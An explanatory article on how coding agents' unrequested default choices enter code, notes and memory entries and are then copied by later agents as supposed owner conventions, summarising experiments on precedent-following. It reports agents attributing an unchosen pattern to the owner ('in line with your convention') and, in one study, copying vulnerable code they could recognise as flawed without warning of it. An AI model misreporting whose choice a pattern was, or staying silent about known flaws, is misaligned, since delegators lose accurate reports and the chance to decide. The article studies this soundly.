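# How AI agents' default choices become the conventions that later agents follow

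## What the loop is and the terms needed to follow it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks with little supervision. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a file editor or a command line, and works towards a given goal. People usually state that goal in a few sentences that leave most details of the program open, so the agent decides them itself. Its choices remain in the project's code, documents and notes. A later agent on the same project reads them and may take them for what the person in charge wanted, so a choice that no person made can become a rule of the project.

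Coding agents have spread fast enough for this to matter in practice. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, for traces of coding agents. They estimated that 22 to 29 percent had adopted an agent by February 2026. About 12 percent of the projects contained files that configure or instruct an agent, and agents sometimes write these files themselves.

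### How a run gets its context

A run is one session of an agent's work. The model has no memory of earlier runs. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Anything the run uses from the project's past has to enter that window as text. The *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and standing instructions, puts it there.

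*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness starts with general instructions and a list of tools. It then adds, in order, a message about the folders in which the agent may write and the commands that need permission, any instructions from the developer's own settings, "user instructions" gathered from several sources, and a line or two about the current folder. The task comes last. The model responds with either a closing message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. Most of the project's code enters the context this way, file by file, as the agent opens it.

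The standing instructions are usually kept in an *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads into the context at the start of a run. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads AGENTS.md files before doing any work. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, so the model can depart from them.

The context can also include *memory entries*, which are stored notes from earlier work that the harness retrieves for later runs. In Claude Code, the agent writes these notes itself. Claude Code keeps an index of them and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of every conversation. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature for Codex, off by default, that carries "stable preferences" and "project conventions" from earlier conversations into new ones.

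In each run, the agent therefore works from the task, the instruction file, the memory entries and whatever code it opens. Only the task is certain to come from the person who requested the work. The agent can't easily tell who wrote the rest from the form it arrives in. For example, Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, the same role as a typed request, whether a person or an agent wrote the file.

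*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of an OpenAI team that had Codex write an entire product, observes that anything outside the context effectively does not exist for the agent, including what is in chat threads or people's heads. The agent therefore cannot reach a wish that the owner never wrote down, but its own earlier guess is in the repository (the project's store of files), where the next run will come across it.

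### A small API and its owner

Suppose a small business owner asks an agent to build a web API (an interface through which other programs request data) for a list of tasks. The API will return its data as JSON, a text format made of named fields, but the request doesn't specify how to arrange them. The agent could return a task as a flat object, `{"id": 1, "title": "Order paint"}`, or put the same object inside a wrapper, `{"data": {"id": 1, "title": "Order paint"}}`. The wrapper leaves room to add other information later, such as the total number of tasks, without mixing it with the data, though it looks unnecessary at this stage.

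The first run returns flat objects. A few weeks later the owner starts a second run to tidy up the project, and it leaves a note for later runs saying "this project uses flat responses". The owner then wants a phone app that shows long lists a page at a time, and asks a third run for an endpoint (an address at which the API answers one type of request) that returns both the tasks and their total number. A wrapper would suit this well, but the third run puts the total in a separate response header and explains that it chose not to wrap the data "in line with your convention".

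The owner has no such convention. Nobody ever raised the question, and if somebody had explained it, the owner would have picked the wrapper.

The second run described the project accurately, since every response in it was flat. The mistake is only visible in the word "your", which presents a fact about the files as a fact about a person. It is an easy mistake to make because people word a project's rules, such as "this project uses tabs", the same way they word descriptions of it.

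Both parts of the example resemble real cases. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice between a flat object and a `data` wrapper as one of six test cases, and its tests accept either format. The note resembles what Claude Code produces when a user runs `/init`, a command that analyses the code and drafts an instruction file containing, among other things, "project conventions it discovers". The note would fit less well in Claude Code's memory, because Anthropic designed the agent to skip anything it can derive from the code.

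### The terms

The owner in the example is the *delegator*: the person or team that gives an agent a task and whose wishes should govern it.

A *default* is the option a model picks when neither the task nor the surrounding material settles the choice. To measure defaults, Zhu and colleagues removed all the existing endpoints from a small API project, asked agents to add a new one, and counted an option as an agent's default if the agent chose it in more than half of its sessions. Four agents did the task 15 times each and chose a flat object as the response format all 60 times.

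An *artifact* is anything an agent leaves behind that a later run can read, such as code, a document or a memory entry. The flat endpoints and the note about them are both artifacts. A *precedent* is an existing example, in the repository or elsewhere in the context, that a later run may follow. Artifacts can be precedents, but so can examples written by people, who wrote nearly all the precedents in most older projects.

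A *convention* is a pattern treated as the rule for new work in a project, whether or not anyone decided on it. Teams often agree on their conventions, and listeners tend to assume this when a programmer mentions "our conventions", but a pattern can also become one simply because it was there first.

*Provenance* is a record of who or what produced an artifact, and from what source. The note in the example would have had provenance if the second run had added that it inferred the pattern from code written by an earlier run. *Endorsement* is a delegator's decision in favour of a choice, not just leaving it unchanged. The owner left the flat responses alone for weeks but had never looked at their format, and so had not endorsed it.

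A delegator may notice a choice without endorsing it. Lopopolo's team required Codex to check the shape of incoming data but deliberately did not prescribe a method. He writes that the model "seems to like Zod", a software library for such checks. By his account, the team was content with that choice, and would presumably have been content with another library too. A later agent that refused to replace Zod out of respect for the team's wishes would be misreading them.

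### The loop in five steps

With these terms the mechanism can be set out in order.

1. The task leaves a choice open. The owner asks for an API and does not mention the response format.
2. The agent takes its default and returns flat objects.
3. The agent saves the result as an artifact: endpoint code at first, and later a note as well.
4. A later run reads the artifact as precedent.
5. That run treats the precedent as the delegator's preference and adds another example of it.

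The added example is also an artifact, so the next run enters the loop at step 4 with more precedents than the previous run had. *Entrenchment* is the process by which a choice becomes harder to change because later work copies or cites it. "Treats" in step 5 refers to what a run writes and does, such as attributing a rule to the owner or rejecting an alternative on the owner's behalf. It does not imply anything about the model's beliefs.

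Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of how agents store and reuse information, puts a similar circular dependence into two equations, given here in slightly simplified notation:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user message or a tool's output. The function *R* fetches relevant material from the memory *M*. The model π turns the input, the fetched material and the current goals *g* into an action *a*. The function *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. Each action therefore affects the memory, which affects the next action. Du concludes from the structure of such systems, not from measurements, that one bad write can pollute the memory for many later steps.

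Du's equations describe a memory store, but *M* can reasonably stand for a code repository too. In the API example, *x* contains the owner's request, which does not mention response formats, and *a* contains the flat code. The update *U* takes in both. Unless it also records which part came from the owner and which from the agent, a later reader cannot tell from the stored text which is which.

*Consolidation* is the step in which a model rewrites a conversation or work log into short memory entries. Du illustrates it with a user who corrects the format of a date three times, which the system condenses into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". An entry reading "user prefers flat responses" would look just as well founded, though in the example nothing the owner did would support it.

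Lopopolo's account describes part of this loop in a real project. His team began in August 2025 with an empty repository, and Codex wrote everything in it, including the first AGENTS.md, guided by a small set of existing templates. After five months the repository held about a million lines. Lopopolo reports that Codex "replicates patterns that already exist in the repository", including poor ones, and that the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up the results. This is one employee's description of his company's product, and it gives no counts of how often each thing happened. It supports steps 2 to 4 but not step 5, because it includes no case of an agent attributing to the team a preference the team did not have.

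The experiments so far test steps of the loop separately. Zhu and colleagues measured agents' defaults (step 2) and, separately, the influence of precedent (step 4). Agents told to follow the existing code did so against their own defaults in 359 of 360 trials. But the researchers planted those precedents themselves, so the experiment did not trace an agent's own default from one run into the next. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs all five steps in sequence, and a result about one step does not show that the whole loop occurs.

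### What can go wrong, and what is not wrong

The loop can harm the owner in several ways, and a remedy for one need not help with the others.

The most obvious harm is that a wrong choice gets repeated. Each flat endpoint adds to the code to rewrite if the owner later insists on wrappers, and the phone app that reads those endpoints will need changes too. If the owner had wanted flat responses all along, the repetition would have done no harm.

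When an agent picks a default without asking, the owner also loses the chance to decide, and may not learn that there was anything to decide. This is a loss even if the default happens to be a good one. Before writing the first endpoint, the agent could have described the two formats in a couple of lines, and the owner could have answered in a minute. Later runs have less reason to ask, because the existing code makes the choice look settled. An agent that asked about every open detail would be unusable, so the loss is serious only for choices that the owner would care about and that are hard to reverse.

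Another problem is the false record of what the owner wants. "In line with your convention" may end up in a summary or in the project's history, where a new colleague would have no reason to doubt it. The owner could have every endpoint rewritten with wrappers and still leave the note in place, and the next run could read it and use flat responses again. Even if flat responses are a good choice today, an agent may cite the supposed convention next year, when circumstances have changed, against a proposal that the owner would have welcomed.

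Following precedent is not necessarily a mistake. Zhu and colleagues point out that reusing an existing format keeps a new endpoint consistent with the old ones, and programs that use an API depend on that consistency. Existing code may also reflect a requirement that nobody wrote down. If a second owner had chosen flat responses after some thought and told the first run so in conversation, the code and the note could be identical to those in the example, but the third run's explanation would be correct. The two cases differ in where the pattern came from, which the files do not record.

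The third run might have been right to keep its response flat for the owner who never chose a format, because the API already had several flat endpoints and a single wrapped one could have caused more trouble than it saved. Its mistake was the reason it gave. It could have kept the format and reported that the existing endpoints return flat objects, that it had found no record of anyone choosing this, and that the owner could switch to a wrapper to make the page counts easier to handle.

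## How a model's default choices enter code and documents

In the API example, the owner could have specified the response format in a longer request, but the agent would still have had to decide whether to send a task's identifier as a number or as text, what to call the field that marks a task as finished, and what to return when a program asks for a task that doesn't exist. To settle every choice, the owner would have had to write a request nearly as detailed as the program, which would have been most of the work.

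People also leave out choices they don't know about. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that developers often don't specify libraries (packages of ready-made code) in their prompts and may not know which ones a task requires.

### Why tests do not expose the choice

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with what the task requires. When the task leaves a choice open, a fair test has to accept every reasonable option, so a pass does not show which one the agent chose. The tests by Zhu and colleagues accept a task's identifier as either `1` or `"1"`. In the project without existing endpoints, all 360 programs passed, and 359 of them used the option that all four agents favoured. Anyone who delegated the task and looked only at the test results would not have known there was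 a second option.

In all six test cases, the default was the most direct way to write the feature. For example, the agents returned the identifier as the database stores it, while the alternative converted it to text for no reason given in the task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs information from outside the task to choose the alternative. The defaults were therefore sensible guesses, and many human programmers would probably have made them too. They are wrong when the owner prefers the alternative for a reason the request doesn't mention.

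Functional tests can also fail to distinguish between options when one is plainly worse. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) is a benchmark for "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and accepts the agent's code largely without reading it. More than 70 percent of the agent-written code that worked correctly contained exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a defect rather than a matter of preference, but both can get through because people don't test for unstated requirements.

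### Libraries, languages and tools

Twist and colleagues measured defaults in the simplest setting, a single prompt with no existing project. They gave eight models 525 small Python tasks, told them to use an external library without naming one, and collected three answers per task. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The reference solution is not the only good one, and the instruction to use a library may have encouraged some of this, although less strict prompts gave similar results.

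The researchers then asked the models to write the initial code for five new projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was still the most frequent language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language that the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A model may therefore recommend one language to an owner who first asks which would be best, but use another when an owner simply asks for the program.

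All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was run as an agent with files to read. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) is closer to present practice. Ong and Vikati ran Claude Code with three Anthropic models on four newly started projects, using 100 prompts such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". The prompts covered 20 categories of tool, with five phrasings for each, and never named a product. Ong and Vikati repeated every run three times, reset the files after each prompt, and collected 2,430 responses. A model then identified a main pick in 2,073 of them.

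In some categories, Claude Code nearly always made the same choice. It picked GitHub Actions for automated testing and deployment in 152 of 162 cases, and Stripe for payments in 64 of 70. Other categories had no dominant choice. Three runs of an identical prompt produced the same pick 73 percent of the time overall, but only 40 percent of the time for features that update a page in real time.

Ong and Vikati report that, among projects in the same language, the three models shared a top choice in 18 of 20 categories. In their detailed results, however, the models' first choices differed in six of the 20 categories for one of the four projects. To connect that project to its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked the Prisma library 79 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 picked its rival Drizzle every time.

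The survey has limits, most of which Ong and Vikati list themselves. Claude extracted the picks from its own responses. The four projects used only JavaScript, TypeScript or Python, and some picks followed from what a project already contained. Many of the prompts were requests for advice. An owner who asks which database to use will see the answer and can object to it, so those responses are weak evidence about choices that nobody notices. The publisher, Amplifying, sells private benchmarks to companies that make such tools, which gives it an interest in showing that agents' defaults matter.

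The defaults also change from one model to the next. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeats the same prompts with Claude Fable 5, which gave 810 responses. The agent wrote its own code instead of using an outside product in 21 percent of its picks, up from 12 percent in the first survey. The shift was largest for caching, which means storing recent results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57 percent of cases. A project that several models have worked on may therefore contain the defaults of each, with no consistent intention behind them.

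*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by five coding agents. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than in the earlier tests, but much of this variety probably came from the projects and not from the agents. These were established projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from other users) on GitHub, and only 1.3 percent of the pull requests added a new dependency, a library that the project had not relied on before.

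Twist and Zhang also note that a few pull requests set up entire new projects and added many dependencies at once. If that is typical, an agent's library preferences enter a project mostly in its first days, when there is little code to follow and the owner is keen to see something working.

### Models' preferences and people's

Besides choosing products and formats, agents make many small decisions about style, on which programmers differ. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions to the same problems. The solutions in each pair differed in one respect: how many comments they had, how far they divided the work into separate functions, how efficient they were, or how readable they were. A panel of 73 experts rated the pairs on a six-point scale from strong preference for one solution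 to strong preference for the other.

The researchers then had 13 models choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and, in a separate session, between the two pieces of code that matched those descriptions. Guessing would make the two choices agree about half the time. They agreed in 25 percent of cases for the small version of GPT-5, 27 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some open models scored 90 percent or more, but only because they kept choosing the option in the same position. When the researchers swapped the order, these models switched to the other solution.

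Five of the models also rated the pairs on the experts' scale, and most used the extremes far more than people did. GPT-5's ratings had nearly the same overall spread as the experts', but on individual pairs they differed from the experts' mean by 1.85 points on average. A particular owner would be affected by these individual differences even though the overall spread is similar.

The models judged code that they had not written, so the study does not show what style they would produce in a real project. It does add to the evidence from Twist and colleagues that a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its choices. Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, so no single default can suit every delegator, even if it matches the average programmer perfectly.

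### From a working feature to a saved default

Once a feature works, the owner has little reason to look further. The owner opens the app, sees the list of tasks and merges the change into the project's main version. The owner is judging only the feature, but the merge also brings in every default the agent used, and nobody has to justify those defaults because they were never treated as choices.

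Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that agents make even large choices, such as selecting frameworks and connecting services, often in seconds, and that almost no one reviews these as architectural decisions. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) likewise describes agents doing most of the design while users often have little technical involvement. But of the 13 experienced developers observed in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 9 carefully reviewed every change.

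The merged code rarely includes a reason for a default, but agents sometimes record one. In the later Amplifying survey, Fable 5 named a product that could replace the feature for 53 of the 163 features it built itself. For all 16 of its caches, it named Redis, a widely used caching program. In one response, it explained that a simple cache was enough while the application ran as a single process, and that the owner could swap in Redis later. The next reader of a note like this can see that the choice was provisional and what would justify changing it. But some of the notes were only in the agent's closing summary, which an agent in a later run won't see unless someone saves it. Even a note in the code gives only the agent's reason and doesn't show that the owner agreed.

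Defaults enter documents in the same way. If the agent also writes a guide to the API, the guide will describe both the endpoints the owner asked for and the flat format, which nobody requested.

### Which defaults are costly to reverse

How hard a default is to reverse depends on what else relies on it. Even the six small cases from Zhu and colleagues differ in this respect. The last column is an estimate from how such programs usually work, not a result of the experiment.

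| Choice | Shared default | Alternative | What a later change would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | number, `1` | text, `"1"` | every program that reads the API |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | every program that reads the API |
| Response format | flat object | `data` wrapper | every program that reads the API |
| True/false field | `completed` | `is_completed` | the data model and code that uses it |
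| Missing item | error built in the endpoint | error passed to a central handler | the project's own code, if the response stays the same |
| Choosing a label | lookup table | chain of if-else conditions | a few lines inside one function |

Agents have made easy code changes even easier. *The Phoenix Architecture* (2026), an essay on software design, argues that much of what programmers called architecture was really the difficulty of changing code, and that this difficulty is disappearing. An agent can rewrite a handful of endpoints quickly, but it cannot update a phone app that belongs to another company. If it changes how the program stores dates or identifiers, someone must also convert customers' existing records.

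Dependencies become harder to replace as more code relies on them. Replacing a library used in one function is a small job, but a database affects how the whole program saves and searches data. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on building two systems with AI tools, describes a structural default in the early prototypes, which ran slow AI computations synchronously, so the rest of the work had to wait. The report concludes that developers cannot put off such infrastructure decisions.

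Replacing authentication, the part of a program that checks who a user is, can mean moving existing accounts and asking people to log in again, and a mistake may expose their data. In the February survey, Claude Code wrote its own authentication for the Python project in every response where its choice could be identified. In one later response, Fable 5 explained that the hosted service Supabase needed an account and keys that only the owner could create, so it built a login that ran in the user's browser. A later reader who saw only the code might think the owner had wanted to avoid outside services.

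An agent could ask first in such cases. Ong and Vikati counted 136 responses, just under 6 percent of the total, in which Claude Code asked a clarifying question and made no identifiable pick. Responses without a pick, for any reason, were most common for background jobs and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off). About 40 percent of responses in those two categories made no pick, compared with 19 percent for authentication, where a wrong guess would usually be harder to undo.

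## How later agents copy the patterns they find in a repository

After the owner of the task API merges the flat endpoints, the next agent finds them when it opens the code. If it writes another flat endpoint, it may have copied the existing ones or followed its own default, and the result looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to fill the repository with code that the agent would not write by default.

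An experiment of 5,625 trials by Zhu and colleagues provides the most direct evidence available on step 4 of the loop, in which an agent in a later run treats existing code as precedent.

### An experiment with planted code

Most of the trials used a small API for managing tasks and projects, which the researchers wrote with Flask, a Python toolkit for web applications. The full version has six endpoints, each in its own file. Three create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. The agents had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. The four agents were Claude Code running either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex running either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did 15 sessions under each condition it took part in. Every session began with a fresh copy of the repository, so no agent could see code written in another session.

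The study had three stages. In the first, the researchers deleted all six endpoints and found the defaults the agents shared, such as numeric identifiers and flat responses. In the second, they put the endpoints back and rewrote some of them to use a particular option. To test identifiers, for example, they changed `task.id` to `str(task.id)`, which turns the number into text, and left the rest of the file alone. In the third, they made all six endpoints contradict a target option and gave the agent a rule or an example favouring the target. Because the tests accept both options, a separate classifier recorded which one the agent used.

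When all six endpoints used the opposite of the agents' default, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. The reversal was especially clear for the code that chooses a label. The agents wrote a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs without examples, but in none of 60 when every endpoint used a chain of if-else conditions. A default measured in an empty project is a poor guide to what an agent will do in a project that already has similar code.

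### How many examples, and in which files

The researchers also mixed the two options within one repository. They call the task endpoints *local* precedents because they belong to the resource (kind of data) that the agent is extending, and the project endpoints *sibling* precedents. They changed zero to three files in one group and left the other unchanged. The table shows the share of runs, across all six choices and four agents, in which the new endpoint used the option from the changed files.

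| Number of changed files | Changes in task endpoints (local) | Changes in project endpoints (sibling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |

In 45 sessions, Sonnet 4.6 had to choose an identifier format when all the task endpoints returned numbers and at least one project endpoint returned text. It followed the task endpoints, but not because it had overlooked the project files. Those files entered its context every time, and it discussed the conflict in 22 of the transcripts.

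The project files did matter when they agreed with the task files. When only the task endpoints wrapped their responses, Sonnet 4.6 used a wrapper in 8 of 15 runs and Opus 4.8 in 9. When the project endpoints had wrappers too, each model used one in all 15 runs.

The task endpoints are related to the new endpoint by both subject and location in the repository. The experiment varied the two together, so it can't show which one makes local code so influential.

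Results also varied widely between choices, which the averages don't show. With one changed task file, Sonnet 4.6 returned identifiers as text in 10 of 15 runs. But when two files named the true/false field `is_completed`, the four agents adopted that naming style in only 1 of 60 runs, though they adopted it in every run when three files used it.

For five of the six choices, the changed files used the option that agents avoid by default, but for labels they used the lookup table, which agents prefer. A single file with a lookup table led agents to write another in 27 of 60 runs, compared with 47 of 299 for the other five choices combined. Agents may copy an example more readily when it matches their default. But a single file that passed errors to a central handler, which is not the default, was also copied in 27 of 60 runs, so the difference may instead depend on the particular choice.

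The owner's project is simpler than these mixtures, because all its endpoints are flat, which is also the default. For the five choices where the original code matched the default, the agents followed it in all 300 runs.

The researchers then varied which files they changed, keeping the number fixed. GPT-6 Sol ignored text identifiers in two files when those were the endpoints for creating and updating tasks, but it returned text in all 15 runs when they were the endpoints for updating and listing tasks. For field names, Sonnet 4.6 followed one example in the list endpoint in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the other task files. Placement made a detectable difference in three of the four settings tested. The exception was Opus 4.8 with identifiers.

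Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list endpoint has so much influence. It may be because it is the most similar to the new endpoint: both return stored tasks, while the other two endpoints change the data.

An owner who wants to move a project to a new format can't judge progress by counting converted files, because the next agent may copy the one file that hasn't been converted. When two of the three task endpoints had wrappers, the agents wrapped the new response in only 4 of 60 runs.

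### The same test in existing projects

A small API written for an experiment could give misleading results, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in four open-source APIs in Python, Go and TypeScript. For each of two choices, they rewrote the projects' own endpoints to use one option or the other.

One choice was whether an endpoint builds its own error response or passes the error to a central handler. The four agents completed 960 runs, of which 945 passed the tests and had a classifiable result. In all 945, the new endpoint handled errors the way the local code did. Changing the sibling code had no effect.

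The other choice was the response format, which the researchers tested with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. The new endpoint matched the local code in 85 percent of the successful runs. The agents never added a wrapper when the local endpoints were flat (0 of 207 new endpoints), but they omitted it from 62 of 210 new endpoints when the local ones had wrappers. Most of these exceptions came from Sonnet 4.6, which returned flat objects in all 30 runs in the Go project, although every local endpoint there used a wrapper.

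For this choice at least, an agent follows precedent less reliably when it goes against the agent's default. If the existing endpoints are flat, the owner can expect new ones to be flat too, but an owner who deliberately chose wrappers may still occasionally get a flat endpoint.

### A written rule against the existing code

In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the delegator can override precedent by stating a preference. They studied choices of identifiers and response formats, using Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. All six endpoints used an option other than the target. A run succeeded if its code passed the tests and used the target option.

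| Guidance given with the task | Successful runs out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A code example showing the target option | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

The rule specified the target option and gave it precedence over the existing code. The example was a short piece of code, such as `"id": str(task.id)`, with nothing about priority. GPT-6 Sol followed the example in all 30 of its runs. Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 8 of 15 runs for wrappers and in none for text identifiers, the choice on which it had most readily copied a single local file. Zhu and colleagues interpret the example as one more precedent competing with those in the repository, whereas the rule specifies which one to follow.

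The rule worked equally well in the instruction file, with 60 successes out of 60 in each place. The researchers then put a rule asking for wrappers into the instruction files of the four open-source projects, where every local endpoint was flat. The agents succeeded in 117 of 120 runs with the rule and in none of 120 without it.

Two sentences from an owner who knows what they want can therefore change an agent's choice, however uniform the existing code is. But this was an easy test because the rule addressed exactly the choice the agent was about to make and specified its own priority. Real instruction files cover many more topics. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, found rules on code conventions and quality in 74.4 percent of projects' instructions. Rules on building the software and on how the agent should work were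 nearly as common.

Agents also follow existing patterns less consistently in ordinary projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), which examines whether agents obey instruction files, concludes from earlier research that they do not reliably follow project conventions. It cites a study by Hora and Robbes in which agents added mocks (stand-ins for real parts of a program) in 36 percent of their changes to tests, compared with 26 percent for other contributors. Agents evidently bring some of their own habits even to projects with plenty of existing code.

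### Why agents copy

A language model writes code in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text in its context. If the context contains three functions that return `str(task.id)`, a fourth that does the same is a likely continuation. Most code in a model's training data also resembles the code around it. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that software is repetitive and locally predictable, and that a model's output depends on the examples in its prompt and their order and position. This explanation fits their results on file placement, though they did not test it.

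OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* also recommends consistency. Its starter prompt for people who build their own harness around Codex models includes the line "Conform to the codebase conventions: follow existing patterns, helpers, naming, formatting, and localization". The agent must explain why if it has to diverge, but it can copy a pattern without giving a reason, even if nobody had a reason for choosing that pattern.

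Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has had a similar instruction. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison extracted its system prompt from the public source code and posted it as *System prompt for Gemini CLI*. The prompt's first "core mandate" is to "rigorously adhere to existing project conventions".

These instructions are reasonable when people set a project's conventions, but they also protect an earlier agent's choices. For example, the Codex starter prompt tells the model to avoid its stock web page designs, including its bias towards purple, but makes an exception for existing websites, where the agent should preserve the established look. If an earlier run made the site purple, a later run that follows the prompt will keep it purple.

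OpenAI's newer *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to describe their project's conventions in the prompt and suggests an instruction to reuse existing code as long as the result stays correct. Such a description is a better guide for the agent than the code, provided the developer knows which conventions are deliberate.

### Copying without being asked

In the task description for the second stage of their experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many projects ask of their contributors, but did not name the choice under test. The result of 359 out of 360 therefore shows how closely agents comply with a request for consistency, but not what they would do without one.

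Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested agents without such a request. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a careless implementation can cause a memory error, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again from a short description. They used two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. The prompt did not mention the existing code.

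All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code lacked the check. Without an instruction to follow the repository's structure and style, the share of secure solutions fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, depending on the agent. With that instruction, it fell by 39 to 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code made the drop smaller for every agent but did not eliminate it.

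Only part of the gap comes from imitating bad code. A safety check in similar code also alerts the agent to a danger it might otherwise have missed, and these projects had no neutral version for comparison. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues had three agents build new web applications, either alone or next to unrelated finished applications. Insecure applications nearby lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Both effects are small, which is consistent with the weak influence of sibling code in the Flask experiment.

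### The reasons agents give

An agent can copy a pattern without believing that the owner wants it. Zhu and colleagues recorded which option an agent used, but not whose preference the agent thought it reflected. An agent that returned text identifiers might have assumed that the owner liked them, or might only have been matching the new endpoint to the old ones.

After three of the agents had written vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues asked them why they had written it that way. In 76.5 percent of the answers, the agent cited similarly vulnerable code elsewhere in the project. When the researchers instead asked for a review of the code, in a separate branch of the same conversation, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 percent of the time. The agents had therefore often copied a pattern they could recognise as wrong. They seldom mentioned the flaw unprompted, and three of the five agents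 never warned of it in their closing message.

An explanation given afterwards may not describe what produced the code. Even taken at face value, these answers refer to other code rather than to anyone's wishes, so they support step 4 of the loop but do not test step 5.

Neither study varied whether the existing code was marked as an agent's work or the owner's. An agent might give less weight to a pattern if the project's history showed that another agent had introduced it. This information might also make no difference to the agent, in which case recording who wrote the code would help only human readers.

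The Codex starter prompt makes this kind of attribution when it tells the agent not to undo changes it finds in the project folder but did not make, because "these changes were made by the user". The instruction is useful because it protects people's unfinished work. But if an earlier agent session left the changes, the prompt still tells the later agent that the user made them.

### Similar code and duplicated functions

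Agents that copy the nearest code can still miss some of a project's conventions. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in Jinja, a Python library that fills templates with data. Jinja's contributor guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. An agent using Qwen 3.5 Flash added the requested feature, wrote tests for it and updated its description in the code. The agent's work passed all 171 functional checks, but it left out the changelog entry, which the task had not mentioned.

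Agents do not always follow a pattern, even when it appears in nearby code. In Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units a language model reads, an existing function repairs certain malformed characters and then tries again. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second way of processing text to the same function but left out the repair there, although a comment explained why it was needed. This code also passed all its functional checks.

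In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite of copying. They gave agents 75 series of five related tasks in established Python libraries. Each task began a new session, but the code from earlier sessions remained in the repository, so these agents worked with their own earlier code, unlike those in the Flask experiment. From the second task on, the prompt listed the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to use them.

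The agents opened nearly all of these functions but on average called 83.9 percent of the relevant ones in the second task and 69.1 percent in the fifth. By the end, in 50.8 percent of the series, an agent had at least once rewritten the logic of an existing function instead of calling it. The share of tests passed barely changed, so the test results did not reveal the duplication.

The two findings are compatible because Zhu and colleagues looked at whether new code resembles existing code, while Ma and colleagues looked at whether it calls existing code. An agent that reads a function and writes a similar one beside it has copied the pattern without reusing the function. Ma and colleagues counted a rewritten function as a duplicate only if it called at least 80 percent of the functions that the original called, so the duplicates were similar to the originals.

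Another test, with Qwen3.7-plus, fits this explanation. The agent called 67.8 percent of the relevant earlier functions when the prompt contained a short list of them and what they did, but only 29.2 percent when it contained their full source code instead. With the full code, the agent had rewritten existing logic in 94.7 percent of the series by the fifth task. It may have used the code as a template. However, the prompt encouraged the agent to reuse the functions only when it contained the short list, which could account for part of the difference.

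Ma and colleagues did not track formats or other arbitrary choices, so their study does not show whether an agent's defaults persist from one session to the next. Duplication would make such defaults harder to remove. If one run writes a function that formats dates and a later run writes a near copy, an owner who corrects only the first leaves the old format in the second, where another agent may find it.

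## When a pattern in the code is evidence of what its owner wants

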